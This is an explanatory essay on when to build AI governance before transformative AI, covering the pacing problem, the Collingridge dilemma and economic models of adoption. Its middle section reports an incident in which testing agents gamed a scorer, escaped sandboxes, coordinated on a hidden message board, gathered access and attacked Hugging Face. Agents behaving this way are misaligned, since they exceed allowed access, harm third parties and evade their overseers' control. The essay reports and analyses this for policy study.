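# Preparing AI governance before transformative AI arrives

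## The argument and the terms it uses

AI governance is the norms, policies, laws, processes and institutions that shape how people research, build, deploy and use artificial intelligence. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, also includes the study of those arrangements in the field, so a scholar who compares licensing schemes and an official who runs one are both doing AI governance. Most of the arrangements so far are voluntary. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, found that 12 companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models, and that only a small number of jurisdictions were beginning to turn such practices into legal duties.

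Many researchers in the field also argue that AI may one day change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and that the risk of catastrophe would be lower if working rules were ready before that happened. They think better and faster governance research would help get the rules ready in time. This argument combines several claims that need quite different kinds of evidence.

### The chain

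The argument has five links, and each can break in its own way.

| Link | How it can fail | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Research yields usable options | The work describes a problem but gives nobody anything to enact, or describes the wrong problem | How well the findings and forecasts of governance research have held up |
| 2. Governments or companies adopt the options | Decision-makers never see the work, or see it and reject it | Cases that trace a law or a company policy back to research |
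| 3. The rules become a working regime | A legislature passes a law that nobody can enforce | Histories of how long regulators took to gain staff and powers |
| 4. The regime exists before anyone deploys transformative AI | The technology gets there first | The same histories, set against forecasts of when the technology will arrive |
| 5. Risk falls as a result | The rules aim at the wrong danger, or developers find a way round them | Models of acting early and late, and the record of early rules that worked or misfired |

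The chain fails if any of its five links fails. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives each link a 70% chance of holding, provided that the links before it have held. The whole chain then has about a 17% chance of holding (0.7⁵). At 90% per link, the chance is about 59%. So a person can find every link likely and still think the conclusion unlikely.

The proviso about earlier links matters because the links are probably not independent. A government that takes good advice, for example, is also more likely than most to fund a competent regulator. Estimating the five chances separately and multiplying them will therefore tend to understate the chance that the whole chain holds. The risk could also fall even if the chain breaks, since developers might make their systems safe for other reasons. And the chain could hold without research having made much difference, if officials would have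 reached the same rules without it.

There is already some reason to examine link 1 closely. *Advanced AI Governance* sorts the field's work into research that clarifies the problem, research that identifies who could act and how, and research that makes concrete proposals. It found more organised literature on what the problem is than on drafting proposals, and legislators need proposals they can enact. But proposals may be too narrow a measure of what research produces. Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, counts the experts it trains and the trust they earn as well as the papers they write.

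### What the terms mean

Winter and Bullock (2026) define *transformative AI* as AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. Their essay on how governments should prepare for such systems, *Radical Optionality*, assumes without argument that there is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years. The definition is based on the technology's effects, not on anything an inspector could measure in the system beforehand. Historians can be confident that steam power was transformative because they know what followed, but a regulator looking at a new model does not yet know what its effects will be. A legal duty therefore has to depend on something observable, such as the model's score on a test for a dangerous skill.

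An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Dafoe takes a near-identical definition from the philosopher Toby Ord. Permanent loss of potential covers futures in which people survive but cannot recover what they have lost, for example under a totalitarian order that never ends. *Catastrophic risk* is a wider term that covers mass death or damage on a very large scale, whether or not humanity could recover. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be catastrophic but probably not existential. Laws that use the word "catastrophic" set their own numerical thresholds, so an accident could qualify under one law but not another.

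How the harm comes about also matters. Dafoe separates misuse and accidents, where some person or group could have averted the harm, from what he calls structural risks, where nobody in particular is at fault. His example is the combustion engine, which helped produce urban sprawl, strategic bombers and climate change, though no single inventor was negligent. Rules that bind a handful of AI developers can clearly reduce accidents and some misuse, but they seem much less able to reduce structural risks. The claim that "risk falls as a result" could therefore be true of one kind of danger and false of another under the same law.

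*Deployment* here means putting a system to use, whether the developer releases it to the public or uses it only inside the company. In everyday speech, the word usually refers only to public release. Winter and Bullock note that engineers at some leading AI companies already report that current systems write a significant majority of the code for the next generation. A company could use a transformative system in this way for months before any customer saw it, and rules that applied only at release would not cover that period.

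A *working regime* means rules that are in force, with enough staff, information and powers to enforce them. A law that has been passed may still fall far short of this. New York's RAISE Act, for instance, requires developers of the most advanced AI to publish their policies on catastrophic risk, but it doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the legal news service Mondaq. In October 2026, a developer can ignore this requirement without breaking any rule. Even after the law takes effect, state officials will have to read the policies, judge whether companies are following them, and act when they aren't.

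Three dates and durations then make link 4 precise. The *arrival date* is the unknown date at which someone first builds transformative AI. The *readiness date* is the unknown date at which a working regime for it exists. *Lead time* is the time from the first serious proposal of a rule to a working regime, so

readiness date = date of first serious proposal + lead time.

To use made-up figures again, a rule first proposed in 2026 that needs eight years to become a working regime would be ready in 2034. That is two years early if transformative AI arrives in 2036, and two years late if it arrives in 2032. The regime only has to be ready before deployment, not arrival, but a developer can start using a system internally the day it is finished, so it is safer to assume no gap between the two. Research can help by bringing the first proposal forward or by shortening the lead time. Both dates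 are unknown, so it makes sense to estimate how likely the regime is to be ready first. Because transformative AI is defined by its effects, people may recognise its arrival only in hindsight, and a government could be late without knowing it.

### Why timing is hard

Writers on technology policy have three names for the difficulty of timing rules well. People often use them interchangeably, but they describe different troubles.

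The *pacing problem* is the tendency of law to change more slowly than the technology it governs. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects work from an Arizona State University project on the problem. Andrew Askland's introduction uses privacy rules to explain how it arises. Drafters write rules for a technology as it exists at the time. The technology then changes, and soon the wording no longer fits the practices the drafters were worried about. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011) describes the gap widening as technology speeds up while legislatures stall and rulemaking slows. This leaves some problems under obsolete rules and others without meaningful oversight.

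*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which concerns AI in robots and other machines, divides the delay into observational, institutional and distributive lags. The paper proposes to measure these by how late reports come in, how long institutions take to respond, and how long the distribution of gains and losses takes to adjust. The distinction is helpful because passing laws faster does not help a government learn of a change sooner.

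David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what people now call the *Collingridge dilemma* in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) lays out the reasoning. To avoid a technology's harms, people need to know that the harms exist or are coming, and they need to be able to change the technology. They seldom have this knowledge and this ability at the same time. In 1908 it was easy to alter the design and use of the car, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the dependence on non-renewable fuel. Today everybody can see these effects, but change is difficult because so many other things have come to depend on the car. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes Collingridge as writing that by this stage "control has become costly and slow".

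Acting early means acting on a prediction that may be wrong. Winter and Bullock give the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, in which the United States tried to regulate home taping in advance. The personal computer made most of the law obsolete almost as soon as Congress had passed it. Waiting also has a drawback. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that a technology's effects become evident only as people build it into products, deploy it and scale it up. Regulators who wait for much of this knowledge must therefore wait until deployment, but the argument about transformative AI asks for a working regime before deployment begins.

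Collingridge thought that prediction early in a technology's life was futile, and he advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct and to keep their options open. If he was right about prediction, research that tries to specify the correct rules years ahead is close to hopeless, and link 1 would have to rest on research into flexible institutions. Croy thinks Collingridge overstated his case, because prediction comes in degrees. In 1990 people could say far more about the likely consequences of the electric car than anyone in 1908 could say about those of the car. Croy adds that Collingridge's own advice requires some foresight, because keeping decisions correctable costs money, and someone who can predict nothing cannot tell how much to spend on it. This seems right, and it leaves the empirical question of how much researchers can foresee about a given risk from AI, and how far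 ahead.

The *evidence dilemma* is the newest of the three ideas. Bengio and colleagues describe AI capabilities as growing quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The evidence is now robust for cyberattacks and harmful AI-generated media, but for risks from future capabilities it rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Testing systems before release is of limited help because, Bengio and colleagues report, the results do not reliably predict real-world risk and models increasingly distinguish a test from real use.

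Two imaginary governments show how the three ideas differ. The first can pass and enforce any law within a day. This removes the institutional delay at the heart of the pacing problem, but the government still does not know what to enact while the technology is young, and by the time it knows, the technology may be too entrenched to change easily. The second government has perfect foresight, so it faces neither the Collingridge dilemma nor the evidence dilemma, but it may still act ten years late because it has an ordinary parliament that takes time to pass laws.

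The Collingridge and evidence dilemmas are harder to tell apart, because both arise from a lack of knowledge. The Collingridge dilemma concerns the whole life of a technology, which becomes harder to change over time. The evidence dilemma concerns a decision today about how much proof to demand, when a policy can also become hard to change. A government could face this second dilemma even over a technology that remained easy to change, since people might suffer serious harm while officials waited for better data.

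Adam Thierer, a critic of early regulation, argued in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) that the Collingridge dilemma restates the pacing problem with more emphasis on its social causes. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) keeps the two separate and treats the pacing problem as making the dilemma worse. This fits the argument better, because knowledge comes late and lawmakers then need more years to act on it.

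### The main positions

People disagree about how governments should respond to these difficulties. Some want to bind developers early, for instance by licensing only systems that their makers have already shown to be safe. Winter and Bullock want governments to build the capacity to regulate first and avoid burdensome rules for now, a strategy they call radical optionality. Others would rely on markets, voluntary standards and existing law. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) supports the reliance on existing law, claiming that a well-designed, time-tested legal system rarely needs to respond to new technology. Still others see AI as an ordinary technology, like electricity or computers, and would leave it largely to the institutions that handled those. Dafoe warns, though, that people who make this comparison may still see a high level of risk, spread over a broader range of scenarios.

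## Why rules may have to come before the systems

Governments usually write safety rules after something has gone wrong. In the Flash Crash of 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within the hour, and automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new curbs, such as circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use this example in *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay arguing that societies can handle AI much as they handled electricity and the internet.

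Anyone who wants rules in force before transformative AI arrives has to explain why this ordinary method would fail. There are four main reasons. Some harms are permanent. Resistance to rules grows as people come to depend on a technology. A system can be dangerous before its developer releases it. And rapid progress may leave too little time between the first warning and the harm. Each reason rests on its own premise, so a person can reject one and accept the others.

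### Permanent harm

Regulators could learn from the Flash Crash because the markets kept operating afterwards. An existential catastrophe would leave nobody able to repair the damage, so safeguards against one have to work the first time.

Some smaller harms are also permanent. A trained model is essentially a file of numbers, called weights, and once strangers have copied it, nobody can get every copy back. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, mentions the unintended release of Meta's LLaMA model. LLaMA was not especially dangerous, but a dangerous model would be just as impossible to recall after a leak.

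This argument depends partly on a premise that people often leave unstated, that the permanent harm could come without smaller, recoverable failures before it. If a lesser accident always came first, and governments always acted on it, they could wait for that accident before making rules.

A permanent harm can also be extremely unlikely, and someone could object to almost any new technology on the grounds that it might cause permanent harm. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point about catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its developer's or user's intentions with disastrous results. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor call such a risk speculative, meaning that the true risk may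 be zero and that research could show whether it is.

The comparison doesn't clearly favour waiting, though. The astronomers had seven years and a reliable way to measure orbits, whereas researchers who study misalignment don't know how long they have, and their tests are much less reliable. But a government that restricts a technology may never find out what it gave up. Economists have built formal models of waiting that weigh the harm from acting too late against the benefits lost through restriction.

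### Resistance that grows with use

Collingridge's example of the car shows how a technology becomes hard to change once other things depend on it. Rules also become harder to pass, because a company that has built its business around one design loses more from a rule against it than a company still choosing a design. The established company also has more to spend on fighting the rule, and its customers may take its side.

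The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* notes that large technology companies have repeatedly threatened to withdraw their services from whole regions when negotiating with governments, and predicts that AI companies will use the tactic more. The threat only works if people would miss the service, so it should become more effective as adoption grows.

The history of regulation only partly supports this reason. Narayanan and Kapoor list industries in which companies once competed by cutting corners on safety, including steamboats, mining, meatpacking and aviation. They argue that this competition ended once regulation made companies bear the costs of poor safety. Several of these industries were large and politically strong by then, so late rules are possible, although people may suffer a good deal of harm first.

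Their discussion of social media is less encouraging. They say that market forces were probably too weak to make the companies serve the public, and that regulators have been slow to act. But they attribute the difference from transport to the difficulty of proving that a recommendation algorithm caused a given harm, and to the century people have had to develop transport safety standards. Since neither explanation involves lobbying, the case is consistent with growing resistance but isn't good evidence for it.

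Acting early does not avoid lobbying. In the summer of 2026, after AI agents carried out a cyberattack during testing, the chipmaker Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to develop open security tools. *A big week for AI denialism*, published in the technology newsletter Platformer, described the alliance as mostly a lobbying effort, meant to present open-source models as safety tools while regulators were under pressure to limit them.

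Early rules can also become entrenched. The Centre for Future Generations wants faster governance but warns that the EU's AI Act may be premature, will be hard to amend, and could commit institutions to a path that doesn't match how AI develops. Growing resistance is therefore as strong a reason to avoid settling bad rules as it is to settle good ones early.

### Danger before release

Many rules for dangerous products apply when a company puts the product on sale. That works if the product can do little harm while still in the factory. The Centre for Future Generations argues that AI may be different. A laboratory might build a dangerous model on purpose, to study how to make such models safe, or build one by accident and discover the danger in testing. Even if the laboratory then decided not to release the model, somebody could steal it or let it out by mistake.

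In July 2026, an unreleased model did harm outside the company that built it, though nobody had stolen it. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had disabled certain safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves, and the tests ran in sandboxes, computing environments isolated from the internet and from the company's other systems. Agents got out of the sandboxes and compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

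OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from the testing organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 later took part in the attack.

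The agents seem to have been trying to get a passing score. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to trick the automatic scorer instead. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were searching Hugging Face for answers to the test, but Wijk and colleagues later concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the scorer didn't make the check that the agents were trying to get round, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

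OpenAI's two accounts give these dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | During training runs, agents start leaving messages for one another and reach the internet without permission. An internal team notices some of this late in the month. |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about a test run. Staff on call advise that the run can continue. |
| July 5 | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken over an internal system. They repair it, and testing resumes on July 7. |
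| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack. |
| July 19 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems and begins stopping the test runs. |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face. |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly discloses its part in the attack. |
| August 26 | OpenAI and the outside researchers publish their reports. |

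Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summed up the earlier entries as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response. It says the leaders who handled the July 5 problem did not know how much the agents had been communicating.

The incident is strong evidence that rules need to apply before a model is released. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved. A law that took effect at release would never have applied to the prototype. The behaviour began in training, about two months before the attack, and rules on containment and monitoring would have had to apply from then to make a difference.

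The attack also happened during a safety test. Many proposals would require developers to test for dangerous abilities before release, which is what OpenAI was doing. A law that required more of these tests without setting a standard for containing the models during them could make such an incident more likely.

A duty to report incidents would have helped only if it had covered failures inside the company. OpenAI could not have reported the attack on Hugging Face before July 20, because it didn't know that its agents were responsible. But it knew on July 5 that agents had taken over one of its own systems. If the law had required OpenAI to report that, a regulator could have heard of the problem six days before the attack. Platformer pointed out that OpenAI had no legal obligation to publish as much detail as it eventually did.

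The incident is much weaker evidence about existential risk. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", and the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra*, featuring one of the investigators, carried the line "This might be the clearest warning shot we ever get." The incident does show that capable agents can escape weak containment and cooperate in large numbers without being told to. Scenarios in which people lose control of AI usually include both, but they also require agents to keep control against determined opposition and use it to do enormous harm, and neither happened here. The agents were trying to get a test score, and Greenblatt writes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. More worryingly, it reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering access and information for the group.

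The inquiry also had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, looked mostly at events between July 7 and 13, and relied on often unreliable AI agents to read the enormous transcripts. Their remit did not include judging whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that OpenAI later disclosed six more instances of unexpected or concerning behaviour, and raises the question of how far such incidents support the stronger claim.

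Governments may not need new rules for AI development if OpenAI was simply careless, because the threat of paying damages might be enough to make companies take care. Rules that reach inside a laboratory would also burden a great deal of harmless research. This argument against new rules is strongest where a company could pay for the damage, and weak where the damage would exceed everything the company owns, since a bankrupt company cannot compensate anyone.

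### Warnings that come too late

Correction after failure needs time. Suppose that w is the time between the first clear sign of a danger and serious harm, n is the time people take to notice the sign, and r is the time they take to respond. Waiting for a warning works only if

w > n + r.

If AI progress speeds up by a factor of k, a warning period of w years shrinks to roughly w/k years, while parliaments and courts work at the same pace as before. Suppose a danger would give six years' warning at today's rate of progress, and a government needs three years to notice and respond. The government would have three years to spare. If progress became four times as fast, the warning would shrink to eighteen months and the government would respond eighteen months too late.

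The Centre for Future Generations cites estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI that the computing power used to train AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. Together these make a gain of 12 to 15 times a year, which compounds to between about 1,700 and 3,400 times over three years, less time than the AI Act took to pass. These figures are uncertain, and they measure the resources that go into AI systems. Danger need not grow at anything like the same rate.

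The Centre expects the process to speed up as AI systems do more of the work of AI research, so that years of progress might take months. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this, noting that AI development already relies heavily on AI. They expect its role to grow gradually rather than in a single leap. Warning times could therefore shrink a great deal or only a little, depending on how much automated research speeds up further AI research.

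The Hugging Face incident is one small data point on warning time. The first message appeared on the agents' board on May 12, and the attack began 60 days later. OpenAI owned the computers and held all the records but did not put the signs together in time. However, this was mostly a failure to notice, which passing laws faster would not have fixed.

Rapid AI progress, if it happens, would also be a problem for people who want detailed rules in advance. The same Centre for Future Generations paper warns that it could make governance frameworks obsolete within months of coming into force. The prospect of rapid progress is therefore a better argument for having officials who can notice a danger and already have the power to act on it.

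### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor reject an assumption behind much of this reasoning, that the world will change soon after a powerful system arrives. *AI as Normal Technology* divides technological change into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. People and organisations then adopt the products, and diffusion is the wider social process by which their use spreads. Methods can improve very quickly without much effect on society, because the later stages depend on how fast people and institutions change.

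Electricity is the main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, the gains hardly showed in the productivity statistics. Factory owners benefited only when they redesigned whole factories around the production line and changed how they trained and managed their workers.

Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes could do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In an earlier survey of about 50 uses of statistics to predict individuals' behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, they found mostly techniques that were decades old. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5%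 to 3.5% of working hours. These figures are now two years old, but they show that many people can try a technology without depending on it.

If this is right, transformative AI has no single arrival date. Its effects will reach medicine, law and transport at different times, and regulators in each field can watch and adjust. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that risks come mainly from deployment rather than development, so they approve of regulators who focus on how people use AI, which hospitals and airlines already have.

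For catastrophic risks, the essay *AI as Normal Technology* recommends resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. Austin ML Journal Club's 2025 summary, which has the same title, lists four kinds of measure: those that protect democratic institutions and civil society, those that build the technical and policy skills needed for defence, those that help however AI develops, and those that make sense only if AI stays under human control.

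Kapoor and Narayanan give more detail in a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. When the internet allowed malicious programs to spread between computers, companies paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and released fixes faster, and governments did not restrict access to computers. They suggest defending against biological attacks by screening synthetic biology orders better and tracking dangerous materials more closely, which would work whether or not the attacker used AI.

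Restricting AI models would do less, in their view, because freely downloadable models are at most a few months behind the best, so a restriction would gain only that much time. It could also do harm by concentrating power in the few hands that keep powerful AI, and they consider the abuse of concentrated power a more likely danger than a system nobody can control. This is their most serious objection to advance rules, because it means a precaution against one future can do damage in another.

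### How much of the case remains

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the essay's theses, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that AI progress has strict speed limits, and that governments can give speculative risks a low priority. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* criticizes the essay's reasoning instead. It argues that AI's effects may well be gradual at first, but that this doesn't show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. It adds that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right anyway, because defenders must not slow down while their adversaries speed up.

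The most damaging reply is that slow diffusion limits customers, who have to reorganise their work before AI changes much, but not attackers or developers. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that it does not limit attackers, and their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. Developers can use a model the day they finish it. No customer had adopted the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so slow adoption gave no protection there.

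Resilience is an alternative to restricting developers, but it also requires governance in advance. Governments would have to pass laws, find money and build early warning systems before an attack came. Kapoor and Narayanan called the record underwhelming and said they had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency and auditing.

Even if AI as Normal Technology is right that AI will diffuse slowly, almost all of the danger before release remains. Its September 2026 essay on the recent incidents, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, says that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. It adds that controlling more capable agents is not a solved problem, and it calls for legal liability and for standards governing how AI companies organise themselves. Those standards would apply to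 laboratories before release, and people who fear extinction and people who fear ordinary negligence can both support them.

The argument that industries resist regulation more as they grow still holds, but in a weaker form. Slow adoption gives governments longer to act before an industry becomes too powerful, but starting early remains an advantage. One of the essay's own success stories supports this. American regulators began overseeing self-driving cars while they were rare. They set light rules, collected evidence and maintained the threat of revoking a company's licence. Cruise, one of the more aggressive companies, lost its licence and fell behind its more careful rival Waymo.

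Speed is a much weaker reason to write rules early if the economy changes slowly enough for regulators to keep up. It is still some reason to prepare early for cyberattacks and other misuse, because defenders may have only a few months before a new AI ability becomes freely available.

Permanent harm is the weakest reason for writing rules early if catastrophic misalignment is a speculative risk. In that case, the sensible response is to find out whether the risk is real, and drastic restrictions would be premature. The deaths from an engineered pandemic would still be permanent harm, but on this view the rules worth having ready would apply mainly to companies that sell synthetic DNA.

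## Economic models of acting early and of waiting

Restricting a new technology delays its benefits, but allowing it may cause irreversible harm. The choice would be easier if people knew how dangerous the technology was, and they can find out in two ways. They learn by use when companies, hospitals and criminals try the technology and the results become visible, but this exposes people to the harm. They also learn by waiting, because researchers can keep studying a technology that hardly anyone uses yet, though this delays the benefits.

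Economists who model the problem usually use "waiting" to mean holding back the technology, whereas people who argue about policy usually use it to mean holding back the rules. In this section, *allowing first* means letting people use a technology now and restricting it if harm appears. *Restricting first* means holding the technology back until there is better evidence that it is safe.

The models are theoretical and show which conclusions follow from which assumptions. Most of their numbers are guesses or other people's judgments.

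### A two-period example

The simplest model comes from *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) by Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto. The model has two periods. Using AI throughout the economy brings a benefit b in each period. With probability μ, AI turns out to be harmful, and using it also does damage d, which is larger than b. Benefits and damage in the second period are discounted slightly, by a factor δ.

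Suppose b = 1, d = 6, μ = 20% and δ = 0.9. With only one period and nothing to learn, AI would not be worth using, because the expected damage (0.2 × 6 = 1.2) exceeds the benefit of 1.

With two periods, society can allow AI in the first and learn from its widespread use whether it is harmful. The expected loss in the first period is 0.2. If society can withdraw a harmful technology, it gains 1 in the second period in the 80% of cases where AI is safe, and nothing in the rest. The expected value is −0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.52.

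If society cannot withdraw the technology, it keeps losing 5 (damage of 6 minus the benefit of 1) in the other 20% of cases. The expected value is then −0.2 + 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.2 × 5) = −0.38.

Restricting AI first has a value of zero in the first period. Suppose laboratory tests in that period have a 50% chance of detecting the harm if it exists, and society allows AI in the second period unless the tests detect harm. AI is then safe in 80% of cases and harmful but undetected in 10%, so the expected value is 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.1 × 5) = 0.27.

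| Policy | If society can withdraw AI | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Allow first, restrict if harm appears | 0.52 | −0.38 |
| Restrict first, allow if tests find no harm | 0.27 | 0.27 |

A government facing these numbers should wait to regulate AI if the harm is reversible, and should restrict it at once if it isn't. Most real cases are somewhere in between. If η is the chance that society cannot withdraw the technology, allowing it first is worth 0.52 − 0.9η, and restricting it first is better once η exceeds about 28%.

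With reversible harm, Gans's condition for allowing first rather than never using AI is

μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb),

which is about 27.5% here. (The conference draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the condition in its own proof gives a plus.) Without learning, the limit would be b/d, or 16.7%. So it can make sense to allow something that people expect to do net harm at first, because of what its use will teach them.

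Good tests can reverse this conclusion. If tests would catch the harm with probability λ, restricting first is worth 0.9 × (λ − 0.2) as long as λ is above 0.2. Once λ exceeds about 0.78, restricting first is better even when the harm is reversible. Gans calls learning from such tests "lab learning" and notes that it is common for drugs and building codes. Lab learning works less well when the harm depends on how people respond. For example, a social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial and change behaviour only after wide release.

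For AI, λ may well be low, since Bengio and colleagues found that pre-release tests don't reliably predict real-world risk. The model also assumes that testing is harmless, but the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test.

Gans finds that a limited trial can be worthwhile even if it is irreversible. In the model, the chance of discovering the harm through use equals the share of the economy using AI. If the probability of harm is 17% and laboratory tests provide no information, letting about half the economy use AI in the first period is worth about 0.16, compared with zero for never using it. At 20%, no irreversible trial is worthwhile, so a small change in the estimated probability of harm can change the decision.

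In a commentary for general readers, Gans (2024) recommends finding ways to make AI adoption more reversible. Greater reversibility lowers η in the example. For instance, a hospital that keeps its old system working can return to it if the new one fails.

### Learning from time alone

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman make a different assumption about learning. They imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. With probability μ, the new technology has very harmful uses that a disaster will one day reveal. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a rate of λ per year (λ no longer means the quality of a test), and each sector using the technology then has a chance η of being unable to switch back. The rate does not depend on how many sectors have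 adopted the technology, so society learns about the danger just by waiting.

In their numerical example, μ starts at 20% and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average. After 20 years without one, μ falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. A sector should switch when

αN − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (h − α)N/(ρ − g_N)].

N and O are the qualities of the new and old technologies, and g_N and g_O are the rates at which they grow. α is how well the new technology suits the sector, hN is the yearly damage after a disaster, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future. The left side is what the sector gains this year by switching. The right side is the yearly chance of a disaster that traps the sector, multiplied by everything a trapped sector would lose from then on. A trapped sector would lose the old technology's output and suffer damage greater than the new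 technology's output.

The best adoption path is slow at first and then accelerates. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output and that half the sectors using the technology could not switch back. If the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years. By their formula, about 3% of sectors should have switched after 20 years and about 29% after 30.

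A more powerful technology should spread even more slowly in the long run. If it raises growth to 3.8%, only about 14% of sectors should have switched after 30 years, and full adoption should take almost 60. This is because, with ρ at 4%, raising g_N from 2.6% to 3.8% shrinks ρ − g_N in the last term of the condition from 1.4% to 0.2%, so the damage to a trapped sector weighs seven times as much. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a short delay loses relatively little of it.

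This result holds only if the damage exceeds the technology's output and grows with its abilities. If the damage is smaller than the output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman also acknowledge that faster adoption can be best if regulation prevents misuse, and that early use might teach society things that time alone would not. Gans's model explores this second possibility. The two papers therefore disagree mainly about how society learns about harms, and the answer probably depends on the harm. For example, researchers can study whether a model helps design pathogens without releasing it, but they can hardly learn in a laboratory how AI tutors will affect a generation of schoolchildren.

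Private companies adopt too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt in the wrong order. Disinformation, for instance, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A separate tax for each sector, equal to the expected damage that its companies do not bear, would correct both problems. A single tax for the whole economy would slow adoption but leave the order unchanged. If regulators cannot set separate taxes, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a *regulatory sandbox*, in which low-risk sectors can adopt when they choose, while the most dangerous ones have to wait until a set date.

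### Developers who know more than regulators

The models so far assume that everyone learns the same things at the same time, but a company usually knows more about its AI models than a regulator does, and it may want to go further than society would. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) looks for rules that would still work reasonably well in this situation. It finds the worst outcome each rule could lead to, given anything the company might privately learn, and chooses the rule whose worst outcome is best.

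Koh and Sanguanmoo worry most about what they call weak optimism. Suppose a company gains 1 from further development if the technology is safe and loses 1 if it is harmful, while society gains 1 or loses 10. The company will continue as long as it thinks the chance of harm is below 50%, but society would want to stop at about 9%. If no bad news arrives, the company can remain just optimistic enough to continue for years. Koh and Sanguanmoo think this pattern is natural where harm comes rarely and all at once, as in a pandemic or a market crash. There is then no limit to how badly a tax that rises steadily with development can perform in the worst case.

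Their solution is to charge the company a fixed fee for taking part, charge nothing more up to a limit, and require it to stop at the limit. Below the limit, the rule does not distort the company's decisions. If the company becomes so worried that it wants to stop, society would want it to stop too. At the limit, the company must stop even if it is still optimistic. If the regulator also learns, it should move the limit as its own beliefs change, which makes its expertise valuable.

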